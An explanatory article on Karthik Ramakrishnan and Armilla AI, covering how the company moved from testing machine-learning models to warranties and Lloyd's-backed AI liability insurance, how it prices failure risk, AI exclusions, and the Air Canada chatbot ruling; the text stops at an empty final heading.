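# Karthik Ramakrishnan on insuring AI systems and AI liability

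## Who is Karthik Ramakrishnan, and how did Armilla AI come to sell insurance?

Karthik Ramakrishnan is a technology entrepreneur and the co-founder and chief executive of Armilla AI, a Toronto company that sells insurance against the failures of artificial intelligence. Its main product is liability insurance, which pays legal costs and damages when someone else brings a claim against the insured. Underwriters, who decide whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price, usually rely on years of past claims, but AI has few of them. Ramakrishnan's best-known argument is that tests of AI systems can fill the gap. In an interview for Reuters' *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (2025), he said that Armilla had "a ton of data" on how likely a system is to fail in a given use and what the failure would cost.

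### Career before Armilla

Ramakrishnan had earlier co-founded the start-ups Blu Trumpet, where he was chief technology officer, and Gallop Labs, where he was chief executive. Both appear in a copy of the listing *Armilla AI* from Y Combinator, a Californian programme that funds young companies. Gallop grew out of BNOTIONS, a Toronto mobile-software firm, and combined data from apps, app stores and advertising campaigns to guide companies that market to mobile users. BetaKit's *Gallop Labs raises $2 Million seed round* named the Associated Press and The New York Times among its customers.

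Big Viking Games, an Ontario games company that was already a customer, bought Gallop Labs in January 2016, according to BetaKit's *Gallop Labs “sold for parts” to Big Viking Games*. About ten technology employees moved to Big Viking, but Ramakrishnan did not. He told BetaKit that Big Viking had wanted the technology platform and that Gallop would have had trouble raising its next funding round.

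He also worked at Deloitte, the professional-services firm, where he helped set up its AI offerings, and at Element AI, a Montreal company that built AI for large businesses. At Element AI he was a vice-president, led the teams that took its products to market, and specialized in financial institutions and regulators. MaRS's speaker biography, *Karthik Ramakrishnan*, also names Perpetua Labs among the AI companies where he held executive or advisory roles. Such biographies usually come from the speaker and give few dates.

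Ramakrishnan says the idea of insurance came from clients' complaints. Between 2017 and 2019 he built AI applications in several industries with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. This was presumably his work at Element AI, which Bengio co-founded. In Drabik's interview *Insurance for AI?*, he recalled that clients kept telling him the systems made mistakes, and that he wondered how a company could hand control to machines with known flaws. He still expected companies to automate a great many of their processes, and he worried about errors passing from one automated step to the next. His example is an AI system that adds a zero to a $10,000 insurance claim, which leads to a serious loss if other systems then act on the $100,000 figure.

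When he described this to friends in the insurance industry, they told him that insurers would have to rethink how they underwrite companies. A company might need the same cover as before, they said, but the risk would now come from AI, and insurers would need to adjust the actuarial models they use to set prices. "I never considered insurance before then," he told Drabik. He told the story in 2025, when Armilla was already selling insurance, and did not say when the conversations took place. The company, which he helped start in 2020, originally sold something other than insurance.

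### From testing models to insuring them

Armilla, founded by Dan Adamson, Rahm Hafiz and Ramakrishnan, stayed out of public view until October 2021. Borthwick (2021), in *Startup aims to make it easier to deploy trustworthy and responsible AI*, reported that Adamson and Hafiz had worked together at OutsideIQ, which made AI for the finance and insurance sectors, and at Exiger, which bought OutsideIQ in 2017. Adamson was chief executive, and Ramakrishnan, who came from Element AI, was chief product officer.

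The product was software that ran more than 50 automated tests on a customer's machine-learning model, looking for faults such as inaccuracy, bias and fragility. It logged each test and each problem so that an auditor could follow the work. Its first market was finance and other heavily regulated industries. In its launch announcement, Armilla AI mentioned insurance only as an industry whose models needed checking. Ramakrishnan said in the announcement that the company had found models that set higher home insurance prices for single women, and credit data with a hidden bias against new immigrants.

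Ramakrishnan became chief executive between 24 November 2021, when Borthwick still gave Adamson the title, and 28 September 2023, when Armilla Assurance (2023), as the company then called itself, named him "co-founder and CEO" in announcing a new product. The Leadership In Insurance Podcast's *The Future of AI Insurance* (2023) gave him the same title four days later. He may have held another post before then. The Y Combinator listing for the winter 2022 intake describes him as president and chief business officer, but it also gives Adamson a job that he took up only in 2024, so it is unreliable on dates.

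Armilla's new product in September 2023 was a performance warranty, a seller's promise to compensate the buyer if a product misses agreed measures. Armilla had worked on it that year in the Lloyd's Lab, a ten-week programme where start-ups develop insurance products with experts from Lloyd's of London. Lloyd's is a market where many independent insurers sell cover for specialised risks. According to the Lloyd's profile *Armilla AI*, the company designed both its warranty and its liability insurance during the programme, and secured further backing from Lloyd's insurers. Armilla AI's *Launching with Lloyd's* (2025) dates the start of its "AI insurance journey" to the Lab.

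Chaucer, a specialty insurance group, backed the warranty along with Swiss Re and Greenlight Re, which are reinsurers (companies that insure insurers). If a certified AI product failed, its buyer got the licence fee back, however much damage the failure caused. That was one reason for adding a liability policy, which Chaucer (2025) later described as a response to demand for broader protection than the warranty gave.

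Armilla had also developed security software that works alongside a customer's AI system and corrects its faults. In April 2024 it spun this off as a separate company, AutoAlign, with Adamson as interim chief executive. He explained in VentureBeat's *AutoAlign spins off from Armilla, launches AI security platform Sidecar* that there was "an inherent conflict" in making AI systems more robust and then insuring them. A firm that does both has to judge its own repairs when it sets the premium.

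Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Armilla AI hires TD executive as it chases insurance business* that Hafiz had left Armilla at the start of that year, when some of its executives spun out the security products. AutoAlign's April announcement lists him as the company's chief technology officer and co-founder, so his departure was part of the split. Of the three founders, only Ramakrishnan stayed to run Armilla. Armilla still had a conflict of interest after the split, because it assessed AI products for the companies that made them while selling warranties on those products to the companies that bought them. It therefore had an interest in the results of its assessments as well as in selling the warranties.

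As its business changed, Armilla hired people with insurance experience. Jerry Gupta, a former senior vice-president at Swiss Re who had helped to shape the warranty, joined around the time of the February 2024 funding announcement. In October 2024 Baiju Devani came from TD Bank to take Hafiz's old post. Devani had earlier been chief data officer of the Canadian arm of the insurer Aviva, and Ramakrishnan told Hemmadi that knowing AI models was not enough without "the actuarial modelling and pricing for insurance". The company had 12 employees at the time. It also became a Lloyd's coverholder in 2024, which allowed it to launch its liability policy in April 2025.

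### How a policy reaches Lloyd's, and who pays a claim

A coverholder is a firm that writes policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's market. A firm that does this for any insurer is called a managing general agent, and Armilla uses both names. According to *Coverholders*, published by Lloyd's, an applicant for approval needs a Lloyd's broker and a Lloyd's managing agent to sponsor it, submits business plans and financial information, and goes through a due diligence review. Chaucer sponsored Armilla's application.

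Armilla describes itself as the first coverholder to deal only in AI liability. Its Lloyd's profile makes the same claim, but Armilla probably supplied the text, which refers to "our deep technical expertise". Coverholders are common, and Lloyd's *How the market works* reports 3,464 of them at the end of 2022.

In one example from Armilla AI's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, a retailer's chatbot starts quoting a refund policy that the retailer does not offer, and customers bring a class action for the refunds.

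Before any of this happened, the retailer had asked its insurance broker for cover. The broker took the request to Armilla, which reviewed the chatbot, set a price and issued the policy. Armilla could do so because it held a binding authority, a contract that sets out which risks it may accept and on what terms. A managing agent, a company that runs one or more syndicates at Lloyd's, grants this authority. A syndicate is a group of investors, called members, who put up the capital and take on the risk. The retailer may have dealt only with its broker, but its insurers are the members of the syndicates behind the policy. Armilla works for the insurers' side, since a company with a binding authority, called a coverholder, acts as agent of the managing agent and not of the policyholder, according to HMRC's *Introduction to Lloyd's*, part of a British tax manual.

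When the customers sue, the retailer reports the claim to the contact named in its policy. For American policyholders, Lloyd's makes the agent or broker who sold the insurance responsible for notifying the underwriters. If the settlement and agreed legal costs come to US$1 million and the policy has a US$50,000 deductible, the retailer pays the first US$50,000. The insurers, not Armilla, pay the remaining US$950,000, as long as the policy's wording covers the loss and its limit is high enough. Armilla may handle some of the administration if its binding authority provides for that.

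Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex carry the risk, according to Armilla AI's *About Armilla*, and Chaucer led the group when the liability policy launched. Lloyd's does not carry it. The Lloyd's corporation oversees the market, and states that it is "not an insurer or a carrier" and does not process claims. Descriptions of Armilla are often unclear about this. Advocis' *Karthik Ramakrishnan*, another speaker biography, counts Lloyd's of London among the insurers that back the company.

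### Who funds Armilla

Armilla's first announced funding, in 2021, was $1.5 million. It came from three funds (investor Naval Ravikant's Spearhead, Two Small Fish Ventures and C2 Ventures) and from individuals including Bengio and two of his Element AI co-founders, Nicolas Chapados and Jean-François Gagné. Armilla closed its seed round in December 2023 and announced it the following February. Mistral Venture Partners, an Ottawa firm, led the round, and the other investors included MS&AD Ventures, SixThirty Ventures, Morgan Creek Digital, Y Combinator, Chaucer and Greenlight Re.

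The best-sourced figure for that round is US$4.5 million. BetaKit's *Y Combinator and Yoshua Bengio-backed Armilla AI secures $6 million CAD* reports it as C$6 million, or US$4.5 million. Armilla AI (2024) announced "$4.5M" without naming a currency. A notice from the law firm Torys, *Armilla AI C$4.5 million seeding funding*, gives the same number in Canadian dollars, perhaps from a misreading of the dollar sign.

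The total raised is less certain. BetaKit put it at US$7 million in February 2024, while Ramakrishnan told Hemmadi eight months later that it was about US$5.5 million. His figure is more recent, comes from the chief executive and is closer to the sum of the two announced rounds. In January 2026, under a headline beginning "Armilla AI Raises", Armilla AI (2026) announced a higher limit on its policies, up to US$25 million of cover for each organisation. Some company directories wrongly list US$25 million as funding, including VCBacked's *Armilla AI* (2026) and NeuronFeed's *What Armilla AI Does*, which describes a funding round that month that did not take place.

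Chaucer and Greenlight Re own shares in Armilla and have also agreed to cover losses on the products it sells. They gain as shareholders when Armilla grows, but lose money as risk carriers if it grows by accepting bad risks, so they have good reason to watch its underwriting. Their willingness to carry the losses is some evidence that Armilla's tests are useful, but they are not disinterested. The same willingness from AXIS Capital and Convex is better evidence, since neither appears on Armilla's list of investors. Greenlight Re's role as a carrier is clearest for the warranty. Armilla AI's *AI Coverage to Help Your Clients Adopt AI*, a page for brokers, still names it as a financial partner, but the company's list of carriers on *About Armilla* omits it.

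### Assessments or insurance

By 2025 Armilla was selling assessments, warranties and liability insurance with a very small staff, and the Ivey Business School in Ontario made the company the subject of a teaching case. Teodorescu and Mostafa, in *Virtually Guaranteed by Armilla AI*, ask students to weigh the benefits of focusing on one product against those of keeping several in a young company with limited resources. According to the Lawrence National Centre for Policy and Management's *Virtually Guaranteed by Armilla AI* (2025), Ivey's October announcement of the case, Ramakrishnan must decide whether to concentrate on assurance, which has proved itself, invest in the emerging market for AI insurance, or attempt both.

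Armilla could reasonably have stayed with assessments, which it could sell on its own. Every policy depended on capital from other companies and on brokers who had to learn an unfamiliar product. But a policy can bring in income each time the customer renews, while an assessment earns a fee only once. Outsiders cannot tell which business was doing better, because Ramakrishnan declined to give Hemmadi any revenue figures in 2024.

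Testing and insurance also overlapped, since Armilla needs some kind of assessment before it can price a policy. Ramakrishnan chose insurance and made testing part of it. Armilla AI now describes its business as "One focus: AI liability" and says its underwriters draw on experience from the more than 500 evaluations it has completed. It still sells the warranty to AI developers. As of January 2026, each liability policy comes with a certification of the customer's AI system, so the tests that Armilla once sold mainly as a separate product now help it decide whom to insure and at what price.

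## How does he propose to measure and price the risk that an AI system fails?

Ramakrishnan's argument begins with the probabilistic design of AI systems. Conventional software follows fixed rules, so a programmer can usually trace an error and remove it. An AI system instead produces the answer that its training makes most likely, and some answers will be wrong however carefully its developers built it. He told Drabik that this design "guarantees occasional failures". That alone does not make AI uninsurable, since motor insurers also know that some of their customers will crash without knowing which ones.

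He then argues that automation spreads errors, as in his example of the insurance claim with an extra zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a process has ten automated steps and each is right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody checks the work, about 90% of cases get through without an error. His extreme case is a one-person company that runs entirely on AI tools.

He therefore shares his insurance friends' view that insurers must underwrite automated companies from scratch. *Insuring Non-Determinism* (Deighan and Diesinger, 2025) reports a similar point from Peter Bärnreuther, who underwrites AI risks at the reinsurer Munich Re. Insurers have long covered discrimination in hiring, he said, but they used to assess people and now have to assess a technical system whose decisions may be impossible to explain.

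To set a price, an underwriter needs to know how often losses happen and how large they are. Ramakrishnan proposes to estimate both from tests instead of past claims. He told Reuters in 2025 that Armilla can look at the risk "at the source" and project the probability that the model will fail. He told Drabik that this still takes "a lot of data". In an example Hemmadi reported, a lender loses money because its AI system misreads figures in financial documents. Armilla estimates how likely the mistake is and what premium would cover it.

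A Gallagher Re executive quoted in The Royal Gazette, a Bermudian newspaper, described the same choice, asking whether insurers should study lawsuits or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". Armilla AI does some of each. It says the materials its underwriters use include a technical evaluation, governance documents, and data on litigation, incidents and regulation.

### What Armilla tests

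A model assessment examines one AI product in the setting where customers will use it. The OECD's *Armilla Verified*, a catalogue entry that describes the service in Armilla's words, says the assessment covers the product's data sets, performance, fairness, interpretability, robustness and security. Armilla's *Guarantee performance, accelerate sales*, a page for vendors, says it covers more than 100 factors. The assessment also includes red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

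Ramakrishnan considers robustness the most important part of the assessment. In an October 2024 interview that Armilla (2024) republished, he said that Armilla tests a model on data unlike its training data. He considers a model that handles such data well a better risk than one that "loses its mind".

Accend sells software that rates the business customers of banks and financial technology firms for risk. According to Armilla's published test summary, *Accend’s Business Risk Evaluation System* (2024), the software stayed accurate when its input data was altered or incomplete, though its classifications varied slightly when testers ran it several times. The software passed in every area, but the summary gives no accuracy figures, so a reader cannot tell by how much.

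Armilla also checks products against laws and standards. *Assess Risk With the AI Experts* lists the EU AI Act, Colorado's AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework of the American standards agency NIST, and ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. One client, the recruitment software company hireEZ, used a bias assessment to align itself with a New York City law on automated hiring tools. Armilla says in *Building the Infrastructure for Insurable AI* (2025) that it translates such frameworks into tests of actual models. This takes a good deal of judgement, because the frameworks mostly set out duties and procedures, not acceptable failure rates. Armilla has since joined Appia, a consortium that is writing common specifications for showing that an AI system meets its obligations.

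Armilla (2023) said when it launched the warranty that an assessment took "just a few hours". A later page from Armilla offered protection "within two weeks", which presumably includes arranging the cover. The vendor receives a detailed internal report with suggested repairs, and a public report for its customers. Products that qualify also get the "Armilla Verified" badge.

The badge certifies that a product met Armilla's criteria when Armilla tested it, not that the product is free of errors. The result also depends partly on the vendor. According to the OECD entry, Armilla needs access to the model and a representative sample of training and test data from the developer. Armilla checks that data too, but a vendor with unusually clean data could still get a flattering result. The OECD does not vet the tools in its catalogue.

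Armilla says it has done more than 500 evaluations, but to turn test results into probabilities, an insurer would also want to know how many of the products that passed later failed. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions and found no published record of how claims had developed for any of the products that expressly cover AI, including Armilla's.

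### The 2023 warranty

The performance warranty was the first product to back these assessments with money. It refunds the buyer's licence fee if a product with the badge fails to meet measures agreed in advance, such as a minimum accuracy. In its February funding announcement, Armilla (2024) said its three backers, Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer, were "responsible for fulfilling the warranty coverage". On its pages, Armilla offers the warranty to vendors as a sales aid, while Hemmadi reported that large companies were buying it for the AI tools they adopted.

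The launch customer was BUDDI AI, whose software assigns billing codes to medical records. BUDDI AI guaranteed hospitals and medical groups that it would automatically code over 70% of patient charts each month at 95% accuracy. For a hospital with 10,000 charts a month, the software would have to code more than 7,000, and about 350 of those could be wrong without breaching the guarantee if accuracy is counted by chart. The warranty therefore covers a failure rate, and a single disastrous error would not trigger it.

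Ram Swaminathan, BUDDI AI's chief executive, said the warranty had helped "greatly in cutting the sales cycles with hospitals". This supports Ramakrishnan's view that a guarantee helps companies adopt AI, although it comes from a customer quoted in Armilla's launch announcement.

The refund may be far smaller than the harm, since a hospital that bills insurers wrongly could lose revenue, have to repay money and face legal costs. Some remedies are larger. Munich Re insured a start-up that estimates the health of electric-car batteries, and Bärnreuther said that a customer whose estimate was wrong by more than 2% would get back eight times the price paid. In October 2024 Ramakrishnan spoke of cover for "cost recovery or damages that ensue", which is wider than the refund in the warranty's launch terms.

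Armilla still sells the warranty. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance*, which was online in November 2026, promises a remedy if a product "misses a contractually defined threshold" and names Chaucer and Greenlight Re as backers. It doesn't name Swiss Re, which the vendor page still listed in March 2025, but Swiss Re may still be a backer because the newer page introduces its list with "including". The page also gives four examples involving unnamed clients, including one about a contract-review tool and one about an assistant for a bank's financial advisers. All four are about winning or reassuring customers, and none involves a payout.

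### What happens if the probability is wrong

The price of a warranty depends heavily on the estimated probability of failure. In a hypothetical example, a hospital pays $200,000 a year for AI software, and a warranty refunds the whole fee if the software misses its threshold. The insurer estimates a 2% chance of that and needs $3,000 for costs and margin.

Premium = probability of missing the threshold × payout + costs and margin

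Premium = 0.02 × $200,000 + $3,000 = $7,000

The table shows what the insurer should have charged if its estimate was wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

| True probability | Expected refund | Premium needed | Effect of charging $7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67% | $1,333 | $4,333 | $2,667 too much |
| 2% | $4,000 | $7,000 | Correct |
| 6% | $12,000 | $15,000 | $8,000 too little |

If the true figure is 6%, the insurer collects $7,000 per contract and pays out an average of $12,000. Overcharging hurts the insurer more slowly, because vendors with good products go elsewhere and those who suspect theirs will fail stay.

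The insurer could take years to notice. With 20 such contracts, the chance of a first year without any claims is about 67% if the true probability is 2%, and about 29% if it is 6%. A young insurer with no claims may have priced its risks well or been lucky.

Real premiums also include a charge for unusually bad outcomes. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) add the expected loss to the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, each multiplied by a factor the insurer chooses. In the example above, that worst-case average is $80,000 if the probability is 2% and $200,000 if it is 6%, so an error in the probability distorts both parts of the price.

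An insurer that underestimates a risk can still cover its losses if it charges enough. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of companies adopting AI, uses a pricing multiplier of 2.95 to allow for expected losses, severe losses, expenses and the cost of capital. The researchers chose this figure for their model, and it is not a market price. In the hospital example, an insurer that charged 2.95 times the expected loss would collect $11,800, almost enough to pay the refunds at 6%. But if its original estimate was right, the customer would be paying nearly three times the expected loss.

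### Whether tests predict failures in use

Suppose the hospital's software codes 97% of 1,000 test charts correctly and has to stay above 95%. If next year's charts resemble the test charts, the software is very unlikely to miss the threshold. Most of the risk is that they will differ. Ramakrishnan's robustness tests measure how far accuracy falls when the data changes, but the insurer also needs to know how likely the data is to change, which the tests cannot measure.

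The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argued in a June 2026 report that standard benchmarks are "not designed to predict real-world loss", according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). A model with a high score can still invent facts or misread instructions, and developers increasingly train models on the benchmark material. No test can cover every input a system will receive in use. Pocock, the broker's global head of cyber security, wrote that insurers need to understand how models "behave in practice".

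Armilla tests a particular product for a particular job instead of pricing from general benchmarks, and academic work supports that choice. Xu and colleagues studied AI agents, which take actions such as editing databases or making payments. They argue that an insurer cannot price an agent just by knowing which model it uses, because the same model may be harmless in a test environment but cause ruinous losses in a financial one. In their simulated portfolio, adding information about the customer, the task and the agent's actions cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569.

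That improvement is less impressive than it looks. The researchers generated the losses from their own rules because no claim histories for AI agents exist yet. When they tested their risk score on 5,000 real records of coding agents at work, it ranked the riskier of two runs higher only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Munich Re offers better evidence because it has sold performance guarantees for AI since 2018. Its data scientists question a client's developers about how they measure performance, so Ramakrishnan is too sweeping when he says that established insurers use a rule-of-thumb approach. Bärnreuther said that pricing is easy for a product such as credit-card fraud detection, where thousands of attempted frauds a day supply test data. It is much harder for copyright infringement, where such data is scarce. Ramakrishnan's claim is therefore most convincing for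 narrow tasks with plenty of examples and a clear right answer, such as medical coding, and much less convincing for a general-purpose chatbot.

The warranty is also the easiest product to price in this way, because the payout is fixed in advance and only its probability is unknown. A liability insurer also has to estimate the size of a possible court award or settlement, and testing the model provides little information about that.

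### When the model or the world changes

An assessment measures how a product performs on the day of the test. The vendor may later retrain the product, or the supplier of the underlying model may update that model. Performance can also decline while the software stays the same, because the world around it has changed. Insurers use the term "model drift" for a decline after deployment. Ramakrishnan nevertheless said in 2024 that Armilla could guarantee that a model "will continue to perform".

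Munich Re learned about drift when it paid several small losses for an insured company whose model treated short-term hotel bookings as a sign of credit-card fraud. During the Covid lockdowns, many ordinary customers began making such bookings. The model's errors rose, and the company could not retrain it fast enough. The model had been accurate before the pandemic, so it could have passed tests done then.

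Bärnreuther's answer is that Munich Re limits its AI policies to one year and, before selling one, checks how the client monitors its model and how quickly the client could retrain and replace it. Armilla could do the same, and its published assessment of Accend covered regular testing and performance monitoring. A warranty also protects the buyer after the assessment has gone out of date, as long as it is based on performance in use, and the insurers bear the cost of any change they failed to foresee.

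Leung and colleagues judge model drift to be insurable, partly because several insurers already quote a price for it. Those quotes show that insurers are willing to sell the cover, but not that they have priced it correctly. Leung and colleagues also report that a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents found none caused by drift, although seven of the products they studied are said to cover it. Drift may be rare, or it may seldom reach the news. Either way, public incident records give an underwriter almost no data on it.

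### Many clients, few underlying models

The hardest problem is correlated losses, in which a single cause hits many insured companies at once. Most AI products now run on a small number of foundation models, the large general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Armilla may test 100 products separately and find each one sound, but one faulty update to a shared model could still break many of them on the same day.

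Suppose the insurer in the invented example has 100 contracts, and 60 of the products use the same foundation model. Each year there is a 1% chance that an update pushes all 60 below their thresholds. This adds only about $1,200 to the expected cost of each contract. But the insurer collects just $700,000 a year in premiums, at $7,000 per contract, so it would need 17 years of premiums to pay the $12 million in refunds it would owe after such an update.

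Selling more contracts does not solve this. When losses are independent, the average loss becomes more predictable as the portfolio grows. Xu and colleagues show that when losses share a cause, the variance of the average loss never falls below q(1 − q)d², where q is the probability of the shared failure and d is the difference between the average loss in a year with that failure and in a year without it. Leung and colleagues think a premium high enough to cover the worst shared loss would be more than customers would pay, and they found no product on the market that covers such losses across many insured companies.

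Insurers can limit the damage by restricting what they sell. Munich Re caps its total exposure to fraud-detection models, and when it insures against copyright infringement, it tries to have clients that use different foundation models. Armilla's liability policies are limited to US$5 million per model, which restricts how much one customer can recover but not how many can claim at once. Armilla's assessments could still help, because an insurer that records which foundation model each product uses can stop selling policies when too many products depend on the same one. For losses too large for private insurers, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a federal backstop.

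The warranty is safer for insurers than liability cover because they can never owe more than the total fees they have guaranteed. A liability claim can be many times the price of the software.

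## What does the Lloyd's-backed AI liability policy cover, and when does it pay?

Companies that use AI usually have liability insurance already, but most of their policies do not mention AI. Ramakrishnan uses the term "silent AI cover" for the resulting uncertainty over whether these policies pay for losses that AI causes. When Armilla (2025) announced its own liability policy that April, he said the problem could repeat "the early, costly lessons of cyber risk". Leung and colleagues trace those lessons to the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, after which claims for cyber losses arose under policies whose writers had never considered them. In 2019 Lloyd's told its insurers to make clear whether they covered such losses, according to Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?*. For AI, Ramakrishnan proposes affirmative cover, which explicitly names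 AI failures as insured events.

Other policies mention AI but pay little for it. Preet Gill, a broker at Lockton, gave an example in Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times article. A technology errors and omissions policy, which insures technology firms against claims that their product or service failed, might have a $5 million limit but pay at most $25,000 for AI-related liabilities. If the retailer whose chatbot invented a refund policy had that insurance, it would have to pay US$975,000 of its US$1 million bill itself. Lockton sells Armilla's policies, so Gill has a commercial interest in the comparison.

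A policy that doesn't mention AI can also work in the customer's favour. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, an American research organisation, found that some insurers explicitly exclude or cover AI losses, but most have policies that do neither. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that they concluded this silence keeps cover possible but makes a dispute more likely. According to CSIS, general policies written before generative AI are widely thought to cover it. A company with a silent policy may therefore be insured but unable to prove it. That matters commercially because, according to Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance*, large customers increasingly ask AI vendors for proof of cover.

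### AI exclusions in late 2026

An exclusion ends the uncertainty by removing cover. In January 2026, ISO, the part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

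CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report in The Information that state regulators approved over 80% of requests. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a review of state filings had found 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. The headline goes beyond that evidence, because a filing shows that an insurer is allowed to use an exclusion, not how many policies contain it. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions at Verisk, told Jergler in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. AIG, one of the largest insurers to file, says it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

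Some exclusions are worded very broadly. W.R. Berkley's applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleges that AI was involved. In July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

Insurance Insider reported in June that insurers were reluctant to exclude AI because the casualty market was softening and they had to compete harder for business. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

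In a January 2026 headline, Armilla described traditional insurers as in "retreat" from AI risk, but on its page about affirmative insurance, online in November, it wrote that "most" AI exclusions "are not in force yet". The second description fits the evidence better. The ISO exclusions also matter less to Armilla's original product than they appear to. A customer who loses money because a chatbot gave bad advice usually suffers neither injury nor property damage, so general liability insurance would often not have paid anyway.

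### The April 2025 policy

The policy covers lawsuits over a company's AI, whereas the warranty refunds only the price of the software. Chaucer, which developed the policy with Armilla, said it covered hallucinations (false or misleading outputs), model drift and other "mechanical" failures. It was available to American companies for claims anywhere in the world. An Armilla representative told Insurance Journal, a trade magazine, that the policy would later launch in the UK and the European Union, but Armilla still mentions brokers only in the United States and Canada.

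American customers have to buy the policy through surplus lines brokers, who place unusual risks with insurers that are not licensed in the customer's state. These insurers generally do not have to file their policy forms with state regulators, which makes the policy easier to launch and harder for outsiders to examine. RAND found no standalone AI policies in the filings of licensed insurers.

This is liability insurance, so it does not pay for a company's own losses. If the insurer in Ramakrishnan's extra-zero example paid $100,000 on a $10,000 claim, it would lose $90,000, and the policy would not cover that loss. The policy would pay only if the mistake led someone else to make a claim against the insurer.

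Not every company can buy the policy. Tom Graham, head of partnership at Chaucer, told the Financial Times that his group would not cover systems it judged too likely to break down. "We will be selective, like any other insurance company," he said. This is sensible underwriting, but it limits Ramakrishnan's claim in the same article that the policy could encourage companies to adopt AI. Those with less reliable systems, which need insurance most, may be refused.

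### An error alone is not enough

According to the Financial Times, Armilla's policy would pay only if the insurer judged that the AI had performed below initial expectations. A mistake alone would not be enough. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot that at first gives correct information 95% of the time and later only 85%.

The insurer expects a chatbot that is 95% accurate to make 5,000 errors in 100,000 answers. If accuracy falls to 85%, it makes 15,000. Whether the policy pays depends on that decline. If accuracy stays at 95%, the company bears the cost of the 5,000 errors itself, even if one of them leads to a ruinous lawsuit.

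This fits how Ramakrishnan prices risk. He told the Financial Times that Armilla tests a model, judges how likely it is to deteriorate, and pays out if it does. The insurer treats the known error rate as an expected part of using the product and insures only the chance that it rises, much as the warranty does.

The approach is harder to apply to lawsuits. A customer who received one of the 15,000 wrong answers cannot tell whether it was among the 5,000 the insurer expected. It is unclear from Armilla's example whether the policy, once triggered, would pay for claims over all 15,000 errors or only the additional 10,000.

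The launch announcement described a broader trigger, defining underperformance to include an AI system's failure "to perform as intended", along with critical errors, hallucinations and inaccuracies that lead to damages. Under that wording, a single serious hallucination might be enough to trigger a payout. The Financial Times account is probably the better guide to how the insurers meant the policy to work, because it gives a specific condition and Ramakrishnan's words support it.

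Even if the insurer and the company agree on a trigger, they could disagree about what performance the insurer had expected. For example, the company might have tested its chatbot on simple questions before customers began asking harder ones. Small declines are also hard to detect. If an auditor checks 500 answers from a chatbot that is still 95% accurate, the result will usually fall between about 93% and 97%. A measured result of 94% could therefore easily be chance, though a drop to 85% would be obvious.

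According to the Financial Times, the insurer decides whether an AI system has underperformed. On a sales page for AI vendors, Armilla advises companies to ask whether their existing policy defines how "caused by AI" is determined or leaves the insurer to decide when a claim arrives. Buyers have reason to ask Armilla the same question about underperformance.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known chatbot case shows how much this trigger can differ from the legal test. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but linked to a page where the airline said it did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought tickets, flew, applied for the discount and was refused.

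Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "remarkable".

In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including what its chatbot said, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

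The tribunal held the airline liable for one wrong answer on which one customer reasonably relied, without considering how often the chatbot was right. Whether Armilla's policy pays depends on the chatbot's overall performance, according to the Financial Times.

Days after the decision, Ramakrishnan told BetaKit that Armilla's warranty would have covered the error if Air Canada had used a model with that warranty. This was an overstatement, because one wrong answer would not normally have triggered the warranty, which would not have paid Moffatt's damages in any case. Armilla was more careful about the new liability policy in 2025, when it told the Financial Times that the policy would have covered Air Canada's loss if the chatbot "was found to have performed worse than expected".

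Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so nobody outside the airline can say whether the chatbot would have met that condition. Suppose it had always given the wrong answer about bereavement fares but was 95% accurate overall, as the insurer expected. The policy would probably not have paid, because the chatbot's performance had not declined and the insurer had already allowed for its errors. If the chatbot had instead scored 95% in tests but only 85% with real customers from the first day, the policy could have paid, because the chatbot would have fallen below the insurer's expectations even though its performance never declined in use.

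C$812 would fall well below most business deductibles, so insurance would matter only if the same answer had misled hundreds or thousands of passengers.

### The 2026 expansion

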